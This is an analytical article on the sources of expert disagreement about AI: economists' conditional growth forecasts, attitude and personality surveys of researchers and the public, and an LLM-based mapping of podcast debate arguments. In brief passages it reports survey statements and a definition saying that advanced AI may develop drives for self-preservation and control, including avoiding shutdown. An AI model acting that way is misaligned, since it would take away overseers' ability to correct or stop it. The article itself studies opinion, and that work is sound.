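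Economists also mentioned factors that have little to do with how firms adopt AI, such as an aging population, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change, any of which could offset gains from AI. Some thought that rapid AI progress could damage the economy by causing unrest or a catastrophe. These possibilities help explain why the median economist's range for growth in 2050 is so wide if progress is rapid, with a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 7%.

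The historical comparison is most convincing for slow and moderate progress. People had to build the power stations and rewire the factories that electricity required, whereas the AI in the rapid scenario could do much of the equivalent work itself. Permits and public resistance could still delay adoption. But someone who expects a lag of several decades even in the rapid scenario has to explain why machines that outperform people at most tasks wouldn't make adoption faster than it was in the past.

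### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues used the conditional forecasts to measure how much each kind of disagreement contributes. Respondents had given 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates for several outcomes, both overall and for the rapid scenario, and the researchers fitted distributions to these, as in LEAP. They had no such estimates for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged the two and inferred each person's forecast for the merged scenario from their other answers. For example, an economist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 4.5% if it happens and 2.5% overall must expect 2% otherwise, because 0.2 × 4.5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.5%.

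They then split the pooled variance into four parts, instead of LEAP's two. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to rapid progress, and let *D* be the difference between the pooled average outcomes with and without it. The parts are

- the forecasters' own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario,
- their disagreement about the outcome within a scenario,
- their own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), times *D*²,
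- their disagreement about how likely the scenarios are, which is the variance of *p*, times *D*².

For example, suppose that each person in the two pairs from the start of this section makes forecasts with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point within each scenario. The first part is then 1 for both pairs.

In the first pair, both people expect the same growth within each scenario, so the second part is zero. *D* is 2 points, and its square is 4. The average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.3 × 0.7 is 0.15, so the third part is 0.15 × 4, or 0.6. The two probabilities, 0.1 and 0.3, are each 0.1 from their average of 0.2, so their variance is 0.01 and the fourth part is 0.01 × 4, or 0.04.

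Both forecasters in the second pair give rapid progress a 20% chance, so the fourth part is zero. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario are 3% and 8%, which average 5.5%. Each lies 2.5 points from that average, so the variance is 6.25 and the second part is 0.2 × 6.25, or 1.25. With an average of 5.5%, *D* is now 3.5 points, so the third part is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3.5², or 1.96.

The next table gives the results for economists, as percentages of the total variance.

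| Outcome | Year | Own uncertainty about the outcome | Disagreement about the outcome | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2030 | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| GDP growth | 2050 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Labor force participation | 2030 | 85.2 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Labor force participation | 2050 | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
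| Median household income | 2030 | 92.8 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Median household income | 2050 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unemployment | 2030 | 81.0 | 15.3 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Unemployment | 2050 | 73.7 | 25.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wealth of the richest tenth | 2030 | 80.1 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Wealth of the richest tenth | 2050 | 79.0 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

For growth in 2030, disagreement about the outcome within a scenario is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will occur. The smallest ratio in the table is about 28, for the wealth of the richest tenth in 2030. Disagreement about outcomes is also far larger than disagreement about scenarios among AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

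Together, the two kinds of disagreement make up only about a sixth of the variance for growth in 2030, compared with about half in LEAP. The long record of growth gives everyone a similar starting point, and Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the historical data the survey displayed.

### Why disagreement about progress counts for so little

The fourth part is small mainly because *D* is small. The published figures imply that the average economist expects growth in 2030 to be only about 1 percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. Two economists whose probabilities of rapid progress differ by 10 points would then differ by 0.1 points in their overall forecasts. Even if 14% of economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain it would not happen, disagreement about the scenario would have accounted for only 5.1% of the variance,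 about a third of the share that comes from disagreement about the outcome.

Economists would have to believe that rapid AI progress adds about 7 percentage points to growth for disagreement about progress to matter as much as disagreement about its effects, with everything else unchanged. Few of them expect an effect that large, and disagreement about progress can hardly matter to the forecasts of people who think its effects are small.

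The method also exaggerates the contrast somewhat. In the second pair above, the overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.2%, which have a variance of 0.25, but the decomposition assigns 1.25 to that disagreement. It counts the full disagreement about growth under rapid progress whenever that scenario occurs, although only a fifth of that disagreement carries through to the overall forecasts. In the first pair, the decomposition assigns 0.04, which equals the variance of the overall forecasts. If every economist gave rapid progress the average probability of 14%, correcting for this would reduce the ratio for growth in 2030 from more than 50 to roughly 30, which still easily supports the conclusion.

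A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Economists whose probability of rapid progress was above the median predicted only slightly higher growth than the others, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. In February 2026, LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the main survey's figure, but the median forecast for overall growth in 2030 was again 2.5%.

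If this is right, some of the usual explanations for disagreement about AI should matter less for economic forecasts. An economist who uses a frontier model learns a lot about what AI can do but little about how long a power plant takes to build. Beliefs about whether machines can be intelligent also matter less once a question stipulates that machines outperform people. The remaining disagreement is mostly about base rates, which depend on the comparison a forecaster chooses, such as the spread of electricity.

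### Is it really disagreement about AI's effects?

Karger and colleagues describe the disagreement as being about the economic effects of highly capable AI, but their results support a weaker claim. Disagreement about growth in 2030 accounts for 16.1% of variance, with 5.6 points from the rapid scenario and 10.5 from the merged slow and moderate scenario. For labor force participation in 2050, the merged scenario accounts for 32.2 of 39.7 points. Some of the disagreement in the merged scenario must be about moderately capable AI, and some must be about immigration, retirement and trade, which economists would disagree about even if AI did not exist. The survey had no question about what would happen if AI stopped improving, so its results can't separate the two.

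The forecasts for 2050 are also ambiguous because the scenarios specify what AI can do by 2030 but not over the following 20 years. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may picture very different AI in 2050, and the decomposition would count that difference as disagreement about effects. That could be one reason disagreement about participation within a scenario rises from 11.6% of the variance in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050.

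Even for 2030, respondents may have imagined different versions of the rapid scenario. It combines office work, research and robotics, and it has no upper limit, so one person might picture AI that barely qualifies and another something far more capable. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations mostly departed from the descriptions in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But physical work makes up much of the economy, so even modest differences in the robots people imagined could change their growth forecasts considerably.

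Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about progress. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, a much wider range than for rapid progress. But the median forecasts for growth in 2030 were 2% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so moving 43 percentage points of probability between these two scenarios changes an overall forecast by about 0.26 points (0.43 × 0.6). The middle half of growth forecasts within the moderate scenario alone covered 0.8 points, so keeping the scenarios separate would probably not reverse the result.

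Finally, between 11% and 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question and year, were incoherent. For example, an economist might give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect growth of 6% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The gap between the scenarios alone produces a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 4², or 2.56, so their overall forecast must have a standard deviation of at least 1.6 points. If their overall range implies a standard deviation of only 1 point, the variance left over for the other scenario is negative, which is impossible.

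Karger and colleagues dropped such answers from the decomposition. Some may reflect a badly fitting distribution, but others probably come from people who didn't connect their overall forecast to their scenario forecasts. An answer is more likely to fail this test when someone expects rapid progress to have large effects. Dropping these answers could therefore make both *D* and disagreement about progress look smaller. The researchers also capped growth at 10% to keep extreme answers from dominating, which has a similar effect.

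### Cunningham's opposite answer

Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote in a 2025 passage that Karger and colleagues quote. He attributed the disagreement mainly to different views of how fast AI's capabilities will grow, and less to different views of its current impact, its rate of adoption or how easily it can replace human work.

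Cunningham's evidence is a list of 14 published forecasts in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025). In 12 of them, AI adds less than 3 percentage points a year to growth. Of the other two, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's forecast reaches growth of about 18% a year, and a model from the research group Epoch reaches 30%. These two are the only concrete economic forecasts he knows of that involve AGI. He observes that most academic forecasts assume no further growth in capabilities.

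The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu bases his low forecast on an estimate that AI can affect 20% of tasks in the US economy and that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, will be profitable within ten years. He estimates that automation saves 27% of the labor costs of each task. Because wages make up only part of total costs, total productivity then rises by at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Korinek and Suh instead assume that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its explanation of the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek with which jobs AI can automate.

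In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) offers an alternative explanation. He argues that the divide exists largely because economists take "weak links" in production more seriously as limits on growth. Imagine an economy that needs two kinds of work in fixed proportions and devotes half its labor to each. If AI does the first kind for free, everyone can move to the second kind, and output doubles. After that, even much better AI for the first kind adds nothing, because the second kind limits output.

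This dispute is partly about AI, though Coey treats it as one about economics. A task may be a weak link because AI can't do it, which is a claim about capabilities, or because laws or customers require a person. Korinek and Suh's model also makes it hard to substitute one task for another, but it still produces explosive growth because no task remains for humans alone. That supports Cunningham, since similar assumptions about production lead to very different results when the assumptions about AI change.

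Other evidence fits Cunningham's thesis less well. Aghion and Bunel used the same kind of calculation as Acemoglu and, like him, effectively assumed that AI would not improve, so their disagreement with him can't be about future AI. They got about 0.68% a year, nearly ten times his estimate, because they read the research on the calculation's inputs differently. Cunningham also points out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic trends, although he notes that uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters could produce such smooth averages.

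People who assume the same AI capabilities still disagree about their effects. In *The Great Inflection*, economist Clancy and AI researcher Besiroglu debate whether growth would become explosive if AI could do most cognitive work. Erdil and Besiroglu take the possibility of such growth seriously, but gave it only about a 50% chance by 2100 even if AI can broadly replace human labor. Erdil, who also led the work on Epoch's model, doesn't personally expect 30% growth in the next ten years.

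The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different disagreements. Karger and colleagues studied economists whose forecasts mostly lie within a few points of one another, while Cunningham was explaining why published forecasts range from almost nothing to 30%. Differences in capability assumptions could account for most of the range in published forecasts but little of the disagreement among the surveyed economists.

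But one result of the survey counts against Cunningham. If economists and technologists agreed about economics, economists who assume AI that outperforms people at most tasks should forecast growth much closer to Korinek and Suh's 18% than the 3.5% the median economist forecast. A defender of Cunningham could reply that people would still outperform AI at some tasks, and that those tasks are where the weak links would be. This reply has some force, since many respondents also assumed slower progress in robotics than the scenario described.

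Economists' public statements don't resolve this question either. In July 2026 a group of economists warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did (Fortune, 2026). Someone who forecasts 3.5% growth could agree with this warning, since "may" and "could" are compatible with thinking such a transformation unlikely.

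A better test would be to have economists and technologists assume that, by a given date, AI can do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than a person, and then forecast growth over the following decade. They would also forecast growth if AI stopped improving today, so that their ordinary disagreements about the economy could be removed. If Cunningham's thesis is right, the two groups will give similar answers to both questions. If economists still forecast growth near 3.5% under the first assumption, the disagreement is about economics.

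## Attitude and personality surveys: clusters of belief, knowledge and temperament

An economist who expects AI to add little to growth may also think that AGI is far away and will be easy to control. If such views usually occur together, the people who hold them form a school of thought. Schools of thought can hint at why people disagree, because a general prior or a temperament should affect many answers at once, while a mistake about one fact should affect only a few. Researchers look for these schools by asking the same people many questions and examining which answers go together.

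### How to find a school of thought

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between answers. Suppose a survey asks people whether AI is merely a tool, whether they could always switch it off, and whether warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. "Tool" correlates at 0.56 with "switch off" and at 0.48 with "exaggerated", and those two correlate with each other at 0.42. The simplest model assumes a single hidden quantity, or factor, behind all three answers. Each answer equals the factor times a number called a loading, plus noise that affects only that question. With everything measured in standard deviations, the correlation between two answers is the product of their loadings, so the loading for "tool" must be

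√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8

The other loadings are then 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 and 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. Squaring a loading gives the share of an answer's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for "tool". With more questions, one factor rarely reproduces all the correlations, so researchers add others. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The researchers then use their judgment to name each factor, based on the questions that load heavily on it.

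Factor analysis groups questions, while cluster analysis groups people. One common method starts with each respondent in a separate group, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose combination adds least to the variation within groups, until only a few remain.

A clustering method will divide people into groups even if no natural groups exist. Suppose opinions about AI follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle. Splitting the curve at its center gives two groups whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and group membership "explains" 64% of the variance. That difference would be enormous compared with those between professions in LEAP, even though the dividing line runs through the most crowded part of the distribution. A researcher who claims there are separate camps should therefore show that few people hold views in between, or at least that the same groups appear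 in a new sample.

Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, asked 7,973 researchers for their positions on 16 controversial questions in psychology. The main dimension ran from an emphasis on objective reality and universal, quantitative explanations to an emphasis on social context. Tests suggested five or six factors rather than one, and a model with five fitted the answers closely. Opinion divided into two clear camps on only some questions, such as whether personality is stable throughout life. On others, many people chose the exact midpoint.

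None of these methods identifies a cause. "Tool" and "switch off" might correlate because one belief supports the other, since a machine without goals has no reason to resist being switched off. People might also have learned both beliefs from the same colleagues, or an easygoing temperament might make both attractive. Some respondents may tick whatever sounds friendly to AI. All four explanations can produce a correlation of 0.56 and the same loadings.

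### Two outlooks among 111 experts

The "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" outlooks come from a survey that Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, ran for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The list also included doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from an AI safety fellowship. About 10% responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

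Respondents first rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field based the statements on 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates had presented AI experts with arguments about the dangers of AI. Field used the language model Claude to extract the experts' main objections, then reworded the top nine.

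The two outlooks emerged from correlations between the ratings. People who thought future AIs will be tools without their own goals also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They generally wanted AGI sooner. The "agent" outlook combines the beliefs that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

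Field drew a link between two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, so one answer might account for only about 6% of the variance in the other. The diagram shows only the statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the pattern look neater than it would with all nine. For example, 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about, but this belief correlated only weakly with the others.

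Field reports neither a factor analysis nor a clustering of respondents, so the outlooks are sets of beliefs that tend to go together and don't sort the experts into two camps. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

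Safety researchers did differ from the other groups. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. However, their published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of them came from the fellowship, which tends to attract people who already worry about AI. Academics and people in industry were at most 0.43 points apart on every statement, so the broad professions differed little in this survey too.

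### Does knowledge change views?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. It is one of the main arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. More of them (47%) knew the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values. Just 23% knew scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

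The better people knew the term "instrumental convergence", the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. With around 90 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.42 to −0.02. Of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight", 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Few people knew the term, so the 15% represents only three or four people.

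The seven safety researchers may account for much of the link between familiarity and concern. They were about 8% of the people who answered, and their average on the "overstated" statement was 1.4 standard deviations below that of academics. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else in familiarity, and that familiarity and concern were completely unrelated within each group. The correlation across the whole sample would still be

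0.08 × 0.92 × (−1.4) × 1.5 ≈ −0.15

That is about two-thirds of the correlation Field found. A correlation among academics alone would be more informative, because it would leave out the people who chose the field.

If people are skeptical because they don't know the literature, as Field suspects, rather than the reverse, teaching them the arguments should make them more concerned. In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction.

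Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the warnings had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. This is evidence against the idea that a brief encounter with the arguments is enough to change an expert's mind. It is much weaker evidence about sustained study, since the reading took under five minutes. Only about 22 people read each passage, and a simple comparison of two groups that small usually detects only differences above 0.8 standard deviations, although asking the same people before and after makes it somewhat more sensitive.

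Unfamiliarity also doesn't easily explain some respondents' comments. One objected that a passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and added that the same reasoning applied to Moore's law would eventually give transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. This person understood the argument and rejected its method. Respondents may also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. About half (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Fewer than half as many knew that term well or fairly well.

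Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. A skeptic could use this to argue that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. That argument is only as strong as Field's inference about skeptics, since both start from a correlation between knowledge and opinion and assume that the knowledge came first.

Unfamiliarity explains very little of the disagreement at the extremes. The paper opens with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Both have argued about the subject in public for years. For less prominent experts, there is somewhat better evidence that concerned people seek out the literature than that the literature makes people concerned, if only because the fellowship's members chose to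 apply. A convincing test would be to randomly assign places in an AI safety course among students who had not yet taken one, and to survey their views before the course and a year later.

### Other ways of dividing people

The schools of thought that researchers find depend on what they ask. Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI will live up to such expectations. They base this division on reading people's arguments, not on a survey. Someone who expects AI to cure every disease and someone who expects it to kill everyone are both transformationalists, but they would be at opposite ends on Field's statements about danger and control. Most of Field's questions concern those two topics, so they were very unlikely to reveal a school defined by expectations about the speed of progress.

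LEAP's questions cover a much wider range, from drug sales to data centers. The Forecasting Research Institute says it intends to look for schools of thought among the panelists, but it doesn't appear to have published the analysis yet. If a general belief about intelligence or a general trust in trends drives people's forecasts, experts who expect rapid progress in mathematics should usually also expect it in self-driving cars, and one factor should account for much of the disagreement. If experts who expect rapid progress on one question are no more likely to expect it on others, no general trait, whether a prior or a mood, can explain much of the disagreement. Some of any correlation might still come from habits of answering, such as always giving high numbers, so the analysis would need to include questions where a high number means slow progress.

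### What Hinton claimed about mood

Hinton's remark about optimists and pessimists is the best-known statement of the view that temperament divides people over AI. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (Sotala, 2023) quotes more of it from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which Hinton said that whether someone expects superintelligence to be good or bad depends "very much" on whether they are an optimist or a pessimist. He gave the example of asking people how likely a family member is to become seriously ill. An optimist might say 5% and a pessimist might say it is certain. Hinton said a mildly depressed person would say about 40% and would usually be right.

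When Hinton called himself mildly depressed, he was partly claiming to be realistic. He thought that mood leads to more accurate answers than others do, but he offered no evidence for this.

Hinton's change of mind is hard to attribute to temperament, since nothing suggests that his temperament changed in 2022, when his view of AI did. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. That year he began to suspect that what happens inside AI systems might be better than what happens in the brain, and he gave up the long timeline. Temperament may still help to explain why the new belief frightened him, since some people who also expect AI to surpass us soon are delighted.

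In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, writes that reconsidering his work was emotionally challenging because he had built his career and identity around doing something useful for humanity. That kind of attachment would make AI researchers reluctant to worry about the risks whatever their temperament, and a personality questionnaire wouldn't detect it.

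### Personality and attitudes in the general public

Most studies of personality and AI survey the general public or students. *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits* (Talik, 2026) comes closest to testing Hinton's idea. The analysis covered 922 Polish adults surveyed in December 2023. The survey measured positive orientation (a combination of optimism, self-esteem and satisfaction with life) and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions).

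People with a positive orientation did view AI more favorably, but the correlation was only 0.15. If one person were two standard deviations above average in positive orientation and another two below, each would be more extreme than about 98% of the population, yet their expected attitudes to AI would differ by just 0.6 standard deviations (4 × 0.15). Hinton's imaginary optimist and depressive, at 5% and 40%, differ by a factor of about 13 in their odds.

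Two other surveys give correlations for some of the same traits. *GAAIS-J* tested a Japanese version of a standard questionnaire about AI, and *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* surveyed 253 students in China.

| Study | Trait | Correlation with positive attitudes to AI | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talik, Poland | Positive orientation | 0.15 | 2% |
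| Talik, Poland | Neuroticism | −0.11 | 1% |
| Talik, Poland | Openness | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| *GAAIS-J*, Japan | Neuroticism | −0.17 | 3% |
| *GAAIS-J*, Japan | Openness | 0.30 | 9% |
| Medical students, China | Neuroticism | −0.04 | 0.1% |
| Medical students, China | Openness | 0.37 | 14% |

Openness has the largest correlations in Japan and China but almost no correlation in Poland. Conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.30 in Japan and −0.21 among the Chinese students. Neuroticism, the trait most relevant to Hinton's claim, never accounts for more than 3% of the variance in positive attitudes. The results for negative attitudes are harder to compare. Neurotic people had more negative attitudes in Japan and apparently less negative ones in China, but that contradiction would disappear if the Chinese study reversed the scores on its negative questions, as researchers often do.

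*Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 298 people online in the United States. Agreeable and younger people viewed AI more favorably, and people inclined to believe in conspiracies viewed it less favorably. The researchers did not find that neuroticism predicted attitudes, although they had expected neurotic people to be more negative. In earlier research reviewed in the paper, people with egalitarian values, people who distrust science, and people who had seen or read dystopian science fiction also tended to view AI less favorably.

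We can probably learn little from these studies about forecasts of transformative AI. Talik's questionnaire covered whether AI will improve people's lives and work, whether they plan to use it, and whether it is good for humanity, but someone who likes chatbots can still fear superintelligence. Distrust of science may also matter much less among AI researchers, few of whom probably distrust science much. On the other hand, experts have thought about the subject and have more stable opinions, so there is less noise in their answers to hide an effect of temperament.

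### Personality among researchers

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports personality data from about 125 alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI systems do what people want. The respondents scored significantly higher than the general population in neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. Fewer than 15% described themselves as strongly inclined to take risks.

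Hinton's theory predicts that people who worry about AI will be anxious and cautious, as this group was. But the comparison with the general population has problems. Personality varies with age and sex, and most of the researchers were under 30 and the great majority were men, while the population figures came from another study. The group was also well above average in both neuroticism and extraversion. This is unusual, because neurotic people tend to be less extraverted (the correlation in Talik's data is −0.41), so the group may differ from the comparison sample in other ways. And the survey had no comparison group of AI experts who aren't worried, so we can't tell whether anxiety distinguishes the worried from the unworried or is common among young AI researchers.

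The leaders of alignment organizations were exceptionally optimistic by temperament. They strongly agreed, for example, that they see the glass as half full, yet they had chosen to spend their careers on the dangers of AI. Perhaps only optimists start organizations, but these leaders show that people don't have to be pessimistic by temperament to take the danger seriously.

Berg and colleagues could also use researchers' personality and moral values to predict their positions on alignment questions better than chance. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and the most useful predictor of this view was how much a person valued liberty. It makes sense that this moral value would influence opinions about a pause, which would restrict what companies may do, but it need not influence forecasts. The survey was exploratory and tested many relationships, so some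 of those it found probably arose by chance.

Psychologists provide better evidence on whether temperament divides experts within one field. Sulik and colleagues measured traits such as tolerance of ambiguity (a liking for problems without clear answers). Researchers who were more tolerant of ambiguity were less likely to think that people act out of rational self-interest (a correlation of −0.18) and less likely to regard constructs such as short-term memory as real (−0.15). The significant correlations between traits and positions ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 in size, so no trait explained more than about 3% of the disagreement on any question.

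This is a low estimate, because measurement errors weaken correlations. When people took the tolerance of ambiguity test again after six months, their two scores correlated at 0.63. If their answers to the controversial questions were equally unstable, the true correlation would be 0.18/0.63, or 0.29. Tolerance of ambiguity would then explain about 8% of the disagreement about self-interest. Sulik and colleagues found that researchers with similar traits held more similar positions, even after accounting for their areas, methods and topics. This association was about half as strong as the one for research methods.

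A similar study of AI experts might find that temperament has a larger effect, since whether AI will kill everyone is a more emotional question than whether short-term memory exists. But the effect would have to be many times larger than in psychology to explain most of the disagreement.

### How weak traits could produce strong communities

A small difference in temperament can have a large effect on who joins a community. Suppose people go into AI safety only if they worry more than about 98% of the population. In a group whose average level of worry is 0.3 standard deviations higher, 4.5% of people pass that threshold, compared with 2.3% of everyone else. Members of the more worried group are then about twice as likely to join, even though the two groups' levels of worry overlap almost completely.

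After joining, people learn the vocabulary, make friends and build careers. Sulik and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in psychology, because graduate students choose their labs and may prefer one whose approach suits the way they think. Their data only modestly support this. Researchers with similar traits were slightly more likely to have similar sets of co-authors, but the coefficient for working in the same area was 20 times as large.

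Communities may also change their members' opinions by making some views seem normal, but alignment researchers don't seem to copy one another very faithfully. When Berg and colleagues asked them about their own views and their community's, the researchers generally thought their community expected AGI within five years, but most did not expect it themselves.

Self-selection also affects these surveys. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The effect on the link between knowledge and concern is hard to predict. For example, skeptics who know the literature well may reply more often than other skeptics because they enjoy arguing about it, which would make the link look weaker than it is.

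### A better study of experts

There seems to be no good study comparing the temperaments of worried and unworried AI experts. Such a study would need more people than Field or Berg and colleagues surveyed. Researchers need about 350 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, the size Talik found for positive orientation. With Field's 87 or so respondents, they would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more. LEAP's expert panel is about the size needed, so adding a personality questionnaire to it would be a practical way to start.

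The study should ask separately about when transformative AI will arrive, its economic effects and its dangers, and also about unrelated disasters such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic. If gloomy experts give high probabilities for every disaster, temperament affects their forecasts generally. If they are unusually pessimistic only about AI, their pessimism more likely comes from something they believe about AI. Friends or colleagues could also rate each expert's personality, since someone who has just been thinking about extinction may describe themselves as more anxious than usual.

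Even a large survey would not show the direction of causation, because years of working on catastrophic risks could make a cheerful person anxious. The most useful participants would therefore be students, measured before they choose a research group and again several years later. If anxious students become more worried about AI than calm students who join the same groups and read the same papers, temperament affects how people interpret what they learn. If anxious and calm students reach similar conclusions within each group but choose different groups, temperament mainly affects which groups they join.

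## Debate transcripts: where opposing arguments part

A survey can show that people who see AI as a tool also tend to find warnings about it exaggerated, but not how they get from one belief to the other. People often explain their reasoning when they talk at length. In *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), the business school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used language models to compare the arguments of hundreds of podcast guests and find where optimists and pessimists diverge.

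### From conversations to premises

The researchers took almost every one of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman interviews scientists, executives and writers, usually for two to three hours. Language models summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects on people, then split the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types:

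- A definition states what a term covers, such as "true connection requires being deeply seen and understood".
- A current fact describes the present or the past, for example that formal verification of software never reaches complete certainty.
- A forecast predicts something without explaining it, for example that AI will make many jobs disappear.
- A causal premise links a cause to an effect, for example that automation widens gaps in wealth.
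- A value premise calls something good or bad, for example that replacing human company with AI is undesirable.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each step independently, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source material and chose or wrote the final version. A typical argument has five premises. Guests leave many premises unstated, so the models also filled in the ones an argument needed, and 76% of conclusions rest on at least one filled-in premise.

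The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one. On the risk of human extinction, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions make 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after removing those in which both conclusions came from the same guest. For each pair, the models first checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the premises that contradicted each other. Finally, they identified which contradictions would disappear if another one were settled, and the rest are the roots of the disagreement.

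### What the two sides dispute

If every type of premise were equally contentious, each type's share of the roots would match its share of all premises. The table compares the two shares for extinction risk.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of roots | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
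| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

About two-thirds of the roots of disagreement are claims about causes or forecasts. Forecasts are especially contentious, since their share of the roots is 2.4 times their share of the premises. Values make up a smaller share of the roots than of the premises, which agrees with what an adversarial collaboration on AI risk found.

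The 19% figure for facts is low partly because of the method, and the true share of factual disagreement is probably higher. Two premises count as conflicting only if they make incompatible claims about the same thing, and guests tend to bring up different facts. Yann LeCun said that language models give no meaningful help to someone building a bioweapon. Roman Yampolskiy's argument about controlling superintelligence doesn't mention bioweapons, so comparing the two arguments can't show a conflict here even if Yampolskiy thinks LeCun is wrong. By contrast, nearly everyone who discusses extinction makes some forecast about AI's progress, so forecasts have more chances to conflict.

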